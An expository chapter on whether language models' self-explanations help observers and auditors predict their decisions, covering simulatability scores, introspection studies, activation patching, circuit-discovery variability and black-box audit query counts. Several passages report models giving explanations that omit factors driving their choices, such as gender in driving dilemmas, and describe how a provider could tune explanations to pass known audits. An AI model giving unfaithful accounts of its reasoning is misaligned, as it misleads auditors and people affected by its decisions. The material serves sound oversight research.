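The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the NSG is 0.08/0.30, or 0.27. In 1,000 predictions, the observer would make 220 mistakes instead of 300. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions worse overall. The denominator also makes small improvements look large when the observer was already doing well. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 gives 0.40.

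Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. For the first six, each counterfactual was another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, which avoided unrealistic combinations. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers.

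Explanations helped the observers predict the decisions of all 18 models, with NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows seven of them. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
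| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The score rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. Longer reasoning made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users were more useful to observers than the full reasoning traces, which were about five times as long.

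Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining error. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model. The figure includes any cases in which the observers would have been wrong even without the explanation, so it is an upper limit on how often the explanation caused all five errors.

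In one of these cases, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue into the barrier. According to its explanation, the number of deaths was the same either way, and swerving would deliberately redirect the car into pedestrians. When the researchers made the passengers women and the pedestrians men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

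Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models spared the women each time, yet neither explanation mentioned gender. The researchers collected only one answer to each question, so chance may have affected the results.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and its explanation gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. The first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both differed, this pair can't show which of them mattered.

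These cases don't show that models systematically conceal the use of sensitive features. In the income dataset, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed than when those features stayed the same, but they were more likely to mislead when education changed.

NSG also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% across all the models on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted its moral choices better without reading its explanations.

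A developer can reasonably use an average like this to compare two training methods, because the explanations do carry information about how models behave. The average is less useful to someone with a single explanation. Even with explanations from the best models in the table, observers were wrong about nearly one case in five, and the score doesn't show which explanations are bad. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may be too weak an assurance where safety is critical. An auditor can still use a single explanation to decide which changed applications to submit.

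### How the choice of counterfactuals changes the score

People may benefit less from a model's explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some reasoning about facts.

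There were seven kinds of counterfactual question. Three came from language models asked to write variations. The other four were pragmatic changes based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: adding a relevant fact, replacing a key term, altering a quantity word such as "all", or reversing something the question took for granted. The participants made 100 predictions for each kind of question. The last column below shows the NSG formula applied to their results.

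| Counterfactual question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact added | 76% | 82% | 0.25 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 0.17 |
| Quantity word altered | 82% | 84% | 0.11 |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | 0.06 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 0.02 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0.00 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −0.05 |
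| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | 0.05 |

The explanations were the same in every row, so the differences come from the questions and from chance. With 100 predictions per row, a change of a few points is weak evidence. Even the overall gain is only 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking at the question a second time. But persuasive details also misled people. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one participant abandoned a correct prediction after concluding that GPT-4 would classify police work as dangerous.

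Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. A high score with automated observers is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help an applicant.

The score also depends on how far the counterfactuals are from the original input. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B's score fell steadily as they raised the maximum number of changed features from one to three and then to five. An explanation of one decision is less informative about an input that differs in many ways.

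Training can also raise scores on one kind of counterfactual far more than on another. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers. In some tests, the prompt contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and the counterfactual left it out. Training improved detection of a cue's influence by 35 percentage points, but it improved prediction on more general variations of the questions by only about 2. The benefit did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer. A provider that knew which counterfactuals an auditor would use could train its model to do well on those and learn little about how faithful its explanations were elsewhere.

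This could hide discrimination. Suppose a lender's language model always gives income and credit record as its reasons, though it also uses group membership. An auditor tests 100 counterfactuals. In 90 of them, only income or credit record changes, and the explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 63 to 81. In the other 10, only group membership changes, and the explanations lower the number from 7 to 0. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, an NSG of 0.37, which matches the best result among the 18 models even though the explanations were wrong every time group membership mattered. Reporting the two sets separately would give an NSG of 0.67 for income and credit record and −2.33 for group membership.

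### Does a model have special knowledge of itself?

An explanation might help an observer just by giving sensible reasons for an answer, even if another model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG.

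| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary for her age and education. When the researchers changed her profile to show longer service and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet did not. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when they used its own explanation and wrongly when they used the other model's.

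The researchers take the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that someone who sees only its inputs and outputs would lack. A hidden reasoning trace might explain some of the difference, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce one, also had an advantage.

Other models' explanations still produced roughly 90% of the gain, even though each of those models was explaining its own answer and had not studied the model that the observer had to predict. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's self-explanation is better than one from an outsider who has examined hundreds of the model's answers, as an auditor could.

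Sceptics think that models' apparent self-knowledge often has a simpler explanation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models, so the models could have predicted the labels without using information about their internal states.

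*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model has privileged access only if it can report on itself better than another model given the same information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models'. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

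### Training models to explain their own computations

Training may help models that don't explain themselves well by default. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used standard interpretability methods to establish facts about a model, then trained models to state those facts. The facts covered what a pattern of internal activity represents, how activation patching would change the output, and whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer.

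For the last two, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often the whole answer was right, including the predicted new output.

| Model giving the explanation | Effect of patching | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had chosen questions so that removing it changed the answer about half the time. Training made by far the largest difference, but Qwen also learned to explain its own answers better than Llama learned to explain them, which is evidence of privileged access.

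The results for internal activity suggest that this access may depend more on having similar internal representations than on being the same model. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, did worse at first, but improved when the researchers gave it a better translation between the two models' internal states. Llama-3.1-8B also needed little data to learn to explain itself. With 0.8% of the training examples, it reached 71% of its final score for matching the reference descriptions.

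Li and colleagues kept the model they were explaining fixed and trained a copy to explain it. Training changes the copy, so its explanations might describe the original's behaviour rather than its own. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Introspective Coupling* by training models on explanations of their earlier behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour. The models' behaviour still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the models' explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of online posts and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the models explained their old behaviour better than their current behaviour.

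*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that correct answers alone often can't establish introspection, and calls for evidence that behaviour and self-report share a cause inside the model. Guo and colleagues found some by altering internal states at different points in the network. The effects on the model's answer and on its explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty.

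This kind of training could make self-explanations much more useful, but even in the best result in the table, the explanations are wrong about one time in six. Li and colleagues say that people must always validate such descriptions with more rigorous methods in high-stakes uses. An auditor with query access can validate a statement about a hint by removing the hint and asking the model again.

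## Comparing a model's internal states on two inputs

Li, Guo and colleagues graded models' explanations of themselves partly by comparing them with the results of activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. Patching is an experiment on the model, so its results don't depend on how well the model can describe its own workings. But an auditor who can only query the model can't do it.

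### Copying a state from one sentence to another

Researchers often demonstrate patching on the indirect object task, in which a language model completes a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", but it changes to "John" if the second sentence begins with "Mary gave" instead. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, although both are valid prompts.

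Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's state with the state saved from the clean run. The later layers then work from the altered state.

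The component may be a layer, an MLP, a single neuron or an attention head, which is one of several units that work side by side in an attention block. The researcher repeats the third step for every component of interest. To measure the effect, one can use the logit difference, which here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John":

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

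A share of 0 means that copying the state made no difference, and a share of 1 means that copying it fully restored the clean run's preference for "Mary". The logits in the table are invented.

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 14 | 3 | |
| Corrupted | 14 | 16 | −2 | |
| Corrupted, with component A's clean state | 16 | 15 | 1 | 3/5 = 60% |
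| Corrupted, with component B's clean state | 14 | 14 | 0 | 2/5 = 40% |

Component B's state restores 40% of the difference by lowering the score of "John", without raising the score of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch can have this effect just by damaging the model, since the corrupted run begins with a strong preference for the wrong answer. They advise checking the two scores separately. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, apply the same ratio to the score of the clean answer alone, which would give component A 67% and component B 0%.

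These shares need not add up to the whole difference, unlike attributions that satisfy completeness. A late component's clean state already reflects the clean states of the earlier components that feed into it, so copying that state can also restore what the earlier components contributed.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the clean answer. A researcher can also copy a corrupted state into the clean run, which tests whether the component's clean state is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can identify different components. In their example, component C determines the output by combining signals from components A and B, which are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one.

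| When C turns on | Clean state copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted state copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both A and B are on | Only C restores the answer | A, B or C breaks the answer |
| If either A or B is on | A, B or C restores the answer | Only C breaks the answer |

If C needs both signals, turning A on in the corrupted run has no effect on C because B is still off. Turning A off in the clean run also has no effect if either signal is enough for C, since B is still on.

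Real models contain this second kind of arrangement. When researchers disabled attention heads that perform the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of a disabled component's effect.

An auditor should be wary if a provider claims that a component is irrelevant because replacing its state changed nothing. Suppose two components of a lender's model both track membership of a protected group, and the model adds 4 points to the score if either one indicates membership. Replacing the state of one component alone would change no decision, even though group membership does affect decisions. The auditor could detect the effect by replacing both states at once or, more simply, by changing the applicant's group membership in the input and querying the model.

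### Estimating the effects with gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect from the gradient of the logit difference:

estimated effect = (state to be copied in − current state) × gradient

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that this method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components under one common way of counting, and patching them exactly would take a separate run for each. *AtP* (2024) notes that the most advanced models may have billions of components to test.

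Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with a component's state, so it has the same weakness as multiplying a feature's value by its gradient. Suppose the logit difference is the square of a component's state, and the state is 1 in the current run and 3 in the other. Copying the other run's state into the current run raises the logit difference from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the state changes by 2, so attribution patching predicts an effect of 2 × 2 = 4.

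*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding a term for the curvature, which in this example supplies the missing 4. Another remedy is to patch the worst cases exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. A third approach averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

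### How the second prompt sets the question

Patching can only locate components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find where a model looks up the Colosseum's location. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would instead locate the components that track which language the prompt is in. The table adapts their examples for the indirect object task, where the clean prompt is "John and Mary … John gave".

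| Second prompt | What is different | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | The answer is "John", the first name instead of the second | Components that track the answer's name or position |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | The answer is "John", still the second name | Components that track the answer's name but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice gave | No name appears twice | Components that respond to a repeated name |
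| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | All the names | All the components relevant to the task |

If we reverse only the first two names, to get "Mary and John … John gave", the right answer is still "Mary". The logit difference should then be about the same in both runs, and the share restored becomes meaningless because its denominator is close to zero.

Some researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent a key word instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping names, using 500 sentences and GPT-2 small. They looked for attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task. When they measured the effect by the probability of the right answer, they found three of the four heads in one group by swapping names and two by adding noise. With noise, they also found a head that detects repeated names, which they had missed when swapping.

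With noise, another head appeared to make the model worse at the task, although earlier work had shown that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never enters in normal use. In a test of factual recall on a larger model, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

Setting a state to zero can be just as misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and new ones.

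When Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so the model needed their steady signal, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. Without this test, a provider could have presented the earlier result as evidence that the neurons store knowledge of capitals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such controls, in which researchers patch in unrelated states, along with tests on new prompts.

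An auditor with access to the model's internals can repeat a patching experiment exactly if the explanation specifies both prompts, the component, the direction of copying and the measure of the effect. Competitions that compare methods need the same precision. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the task's benchmark pairs each test input with a fixed second input, so that every method is tested on the same comparison.

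### Many circuits for one task

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. Software finds circuits by estimating the effect of each connection and keeping the connections with the largest effects, or by removing connections one at a time as long as the behaviour persists. To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers run the model on the clean prompt, replace the states of everything outside the circuit, and measure how much of the logit difference remains.

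A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in such a test, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, and whether to replace them with zeros, averages or states from another prompt. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Seemingly minor changes in method had large effects on the scores of well-known circuits.

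A circuit with a perfect score may not be the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time when the researchers zeroed all the other connections.

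Each circuit also seemed to be necessary. When the researchers removed either one and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. A circuit can therefore pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity without being unique.

Yavuz found similar redundancy among small groups of neurons. In one case, three small models correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step question about *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in each model and gave them the states they had when the model was asked who the film's main character is (Simba). This made each model prefer "Simba". The method reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 such cases, but never did so when the neurons were chosen at random.

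Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, between 4 and 8 neurons were enough to reverse the preference, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each reverse it. Patching in states from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect probably came from disruption rather than the transfer of a specific name.

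Different circuits may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using words that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but each worked about as well on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. On this view, a provider that files one circuit gives a true but incomplete account, which becomes false only if the provider says that the model uses no other circuit.

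A circuit can also be too general to explain a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs found with one popular method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons were the same from one example to the next.

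Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two discovery methods applied to the same task produced circuits that overlapped by 0.23 on average. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

The circuit that researchers find also depends on their sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard redrew the examples from the same dataset 100 times and found an average overlap of 0.56 between the resulting circuits. Approximation explains only part of this variation, because the exact effect of a connection also varied widely from one sentence to another. They recommend that researchers routinely report how much their circuits change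 across samples.

Better methods can reduce some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a way of scoring connections that made circuits from different samples at least as similar as the leading method did, and often more similar. But they also found that models themselves use different circuits for differently worded sentences, so better scoring can't remove all the variation. In one test on GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common.

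### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured what this variation would mean for a provider that used a circuit in its Annex IV documentation. Following an analysis plan fixed in advance, the study tested whether competent analysts using the same software on the same model would report the same thing. It applied circuit discovery to GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation.

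| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score connections | 7 |
| What to put in place of a removed state | 7 |
| How to construct the second prompt | 4 |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Version of the prompt | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven ways of replacing a state don't use a second prompt, so the plan contained 18,480 different specifications. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether its size was sparse, moderate or distributed.

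The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. For comparison, if four of ten analysts filed one statement, three filed a second and three filed a third, 33 of the 45 pairs of analysts (73%) would disagree.

The most common statement (41.1%) was that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it was sparse and in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of where the same model performs the same task.

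The measure of performance had the most influence of the seven choices, but 59.4% of pairs still differed when it was fixed. Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, so Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The only remaining choice was between early, middle and late layers, but the statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs, above the 20% limit set in advance.

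### The filability criterion

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a statement is stable enough to file. If π* is the share of specifications that yield the most common statement, the evidence is filable at tolerance α when

π* ≥ 1 − α

The loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20%, requires at least 80% of specifications to agree. The observed share was 41.1%. It was still only 72.9% for the simplest statement meant for people affected by a decision, a statement that had two possible versions.

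To apply the rule, a provider would list every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider would then run all the combinations and report the level of agreement and how many produced no result. A regulator would have to check that the provider had not left out options that led to a different statement, but would not have to decide which option was right.

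However, statements can agree without being informative. Mahale also generated random circuits as a control. Those with 1,000 or more connections all produced the same statement, because they touched every component of the model. They would satisfy the criterion perfectly, yet they contain no information about how the model performs the task. The discovered circuits with 5,000 or more connections also produced identical statements, so a provider could pass by filing only very large circuits. An auditor should therefore ask how random circuits of the same size would score.

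Mahale compared circuits of equal size and found that the discovered circuits did better overall than random ones. Statements about layers differed in 27.1% of pairs for discovered circuits and 38.2% for random ones. The discovered circuits therefore reflected something real about the model, but not consistently enough to meet the criterion.

The 73.2% figure may also exaggerate how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, hardly better than guessing between two names. An analyst who checked a circuit's accuracy before filing it would have rejected those. But even among larger circuits, with 2,000 connections, the statements differed in 57% of pairs.

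Mahale also tested whether the circuits were different versions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues had found for their copying task. Pairs of circuits agreed on which sentences they got right barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two studies are hard to compare because Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and varied the words, while Mahale varied the method and included many inaccurate circuits.

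Mahale tested only one small model and one task. The discarded specifications were also unevenly spread across the four performance measures, so one measure supplied 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%. Mahale has published a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, and has specified in advance which results would count against the original finding.

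## Checking a provider's explanations from outside

An auditor who can't see or alter a model's internal states may still be able to submit inputs and compare the outputs with the provider's claims. The number of queries needed depends on the claim. The table uses the loan model (score = a × b² + 4g, with approval at 20) and the declined applicant, (2, 3, 0).

| Claim | Queries needed to check it | In the loan model |
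|---|---|---|
| A stated change flips the decision | 1 | Submit (2.23, 3, 0) |
| The attributions add up to the right total | 2 | Submit the applicant (18) and the baseline (0) |
| Every Baseline Shapley attribution is exact | 2ⁿ for n features | 8, but 1,048,576 for a model with 20 features |
| No smaller change flips the decision | One for every closer input | Unlimited, if income can take any value |
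| A feature never affects the decision | One pair can refute this, but only all possible pairs can confirm it | (2, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1) refute it for group membership |

These counts assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input. If a language model samples its answers, each query has to be run many times. To check attributions of a score, an auditor also needs the scores, not just the decisions.

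### Where the queries go

At ten queries a second, testing all 1,048,576 combinations for 20 features would take 29 hours. Each feature with the same value in the input and the baseline halves the number of combinations, because switching it changes nothing. The auditor can also estimate the attributions by switching the features in random orders. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. A thousand orders for 20 features need at most 19,002 queries, which is enough to detect an attribution that is badly wrong.

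With only a few features, running every combination is better than sampling them. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) points out that if the software can draw the same combination twice, its estimates may still be inaccurate after it has made as many draws as there are combinations.

Minimality is harder to check. Suppose a model has 20 features, each of which can move up or down in whole steps, and the provider says that the smallest change that flips the decision takes four steps in total. To confirm this, the auditor must test all 11,520 inputs that are one, two or three steps away.

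Knowing that the model is monotone would help the auditor. For a lender, this could mean that raising a feature never turns an approval into a refusal, which is true of the loan model. If the lender says that an income of 2.23 bands would have been enough, and the auditor finds that 2.22 would not, then every smaller rise in income alone must fail too. If a monotone model has 20 features, the auditor can also rule out every change to one or two features with 190 queries, each setting one pair of features to its most favourable values.

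The cost of that approach rises steeply with the number of features that have to change. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, developed a method for monotone models that finds a counterfactual changing as few features as possible. It needs

S^O(Δ) × log d

queries, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest number that must change. S is the largest number of features that could each flip the decision alone at any one input, and O(Δ) means at most a constant multiple of Δ. Trying every set of features takes d^O(Δ) queries, which is far more if the model has hundreds of features but only a few matter at any one input. Blanc and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid exponential growth in Δ in the worst case.

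The method counts how many features change, not how much each one changes, so auditors can't use it to settle a claim about the smallest change in income. It also depends on the model being monotone, which auditors can't confirm from a sample of queries, although a single pair of inputs can disprove it.

A false claim that a feature never matters can pass many tests. Suppose applicants have income bands from 1 to 10 and credit records from 0 to 10 whole years. That gives 110 pairs of applicants who differ only in group membership. The loan model gives the two applicants different decisions in only three pairs, those with (a, b) equal to (4, 2), (2, 3) or (1, 4). An auditor who tested ten pairs at random would miss all three about three-quarters of the time.

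Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, give a general rule for random testing. If a share ε of all pairs get different decisions, then about

(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

random pairs will include at least one of them with probability 1 − δ. To have a 95% chance of detecting a feature that affects 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs. If none of the 300 shows a difference, the feature may still matter for a smaller share of people.

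### What true explanations can save

Yadav and colleagues asked whether explanations could reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In their setting, the auditor submits an input and receives a decision and an explanation, both of which are true. The auditor knows the type of model, such as linear, but not its parameters, and must find out whether a particular feature ever affects the decision.

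For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough. Such a model approves an input x when w · x + c ≥ 0, where w is the list of weights, c is a constant and w · x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The decision boundary consists of the points where this sum is exactly zero. Let x″ be the point on the boundary closest to x in a straight line. To find it, one minimises ‖x″ − x‖², the squared distance, subject to w · x″ + c = 0. The standard method is to set the derivative of

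‖x″ − x‖² + 2λ(w · x″ + c)

with respect to x″ to zero, which gives

x − x″ = λw, where λ = (w · x + c) / ‖w‖²

The shortest route to the boundary therefore runs in the direction of the weights, w. Moving at right angles to w would add distance without bringing the score closer to the pass mark. The counterfactual lies just past x″ on the same line, so the change from the original input is a multiple of w. If the counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, that feature's weight is zero and the model ignores it.

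Suppose a lender uses the linear score 3a + 4b and approves applicants who score at least 20. The applicant (2, 3, 0) again scores 18, 2 points short. The weights are (3, 4, 0) and ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 2/25 × (3, 4, 0), or (0.24, 0.32, 0). Income and credit record change in the same 3 to 4 ratio as their weights, and group membership doesn't change because its weight is zero.

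The proof assumes that every feature can take any value. If the lender's score were 3a + 4b + g, the nearest point on the boundary would change group membership, g, by 2/26, or about 0.08. But g can only be 0 or 1, and a search limited to those values would change only income and credit record, because that is closer than switching g. An auditor who relied on the one-query test would wrongly conclude that the model ignores group membership. The same would happen if the lender set the search to keep g fixed.

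How much a counterfactual reveals also depends on the distance measure. If the search adds up absolute changes, the smallest change for the score 3a + 4b, before any scaling, is to extend the credit record by half a year. This shows that no feature has a larger weight than credit record, but not what the other weights are. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one counterfactual reveals the whole linear model if the distance measure is differentiable. For polyhedral distances, which include sums of absolute changes, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

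Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees, using the path an input takes through the tree as the explanation. If the feature being checked is on the path, the auditor stops and reports that the tree uses it. Otherwise, the auditor picks a feature on the path, changes its value so that the input takes the other branch, and queries again. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes, the points where the tree tests a feature or reaches a decision. In practice, the auditor needed far fewer queries. The table shows the results for trees with a maximum depth of 15, averaged over 1,000 runs.

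| Dataset | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit card default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All these trees used the feature in question, so the figures show how quickly an auditor can find a feature that is present. To confirm that a feature is absent, the auditor would have to see every path. A feature can also appear on a path without affecting any decision, if both of its branches lead to the same result.

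Anchors helped auditors less reliably. An anchor gives a range for each feature, such as "income band 1 to 2 and under four years of clean credit", within which all or nearly all inputs get the same decision. In the worst case, anchors tell the auditor of a linear model nothing beyond what the decisions already show. With more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the weights of a model of the census data.

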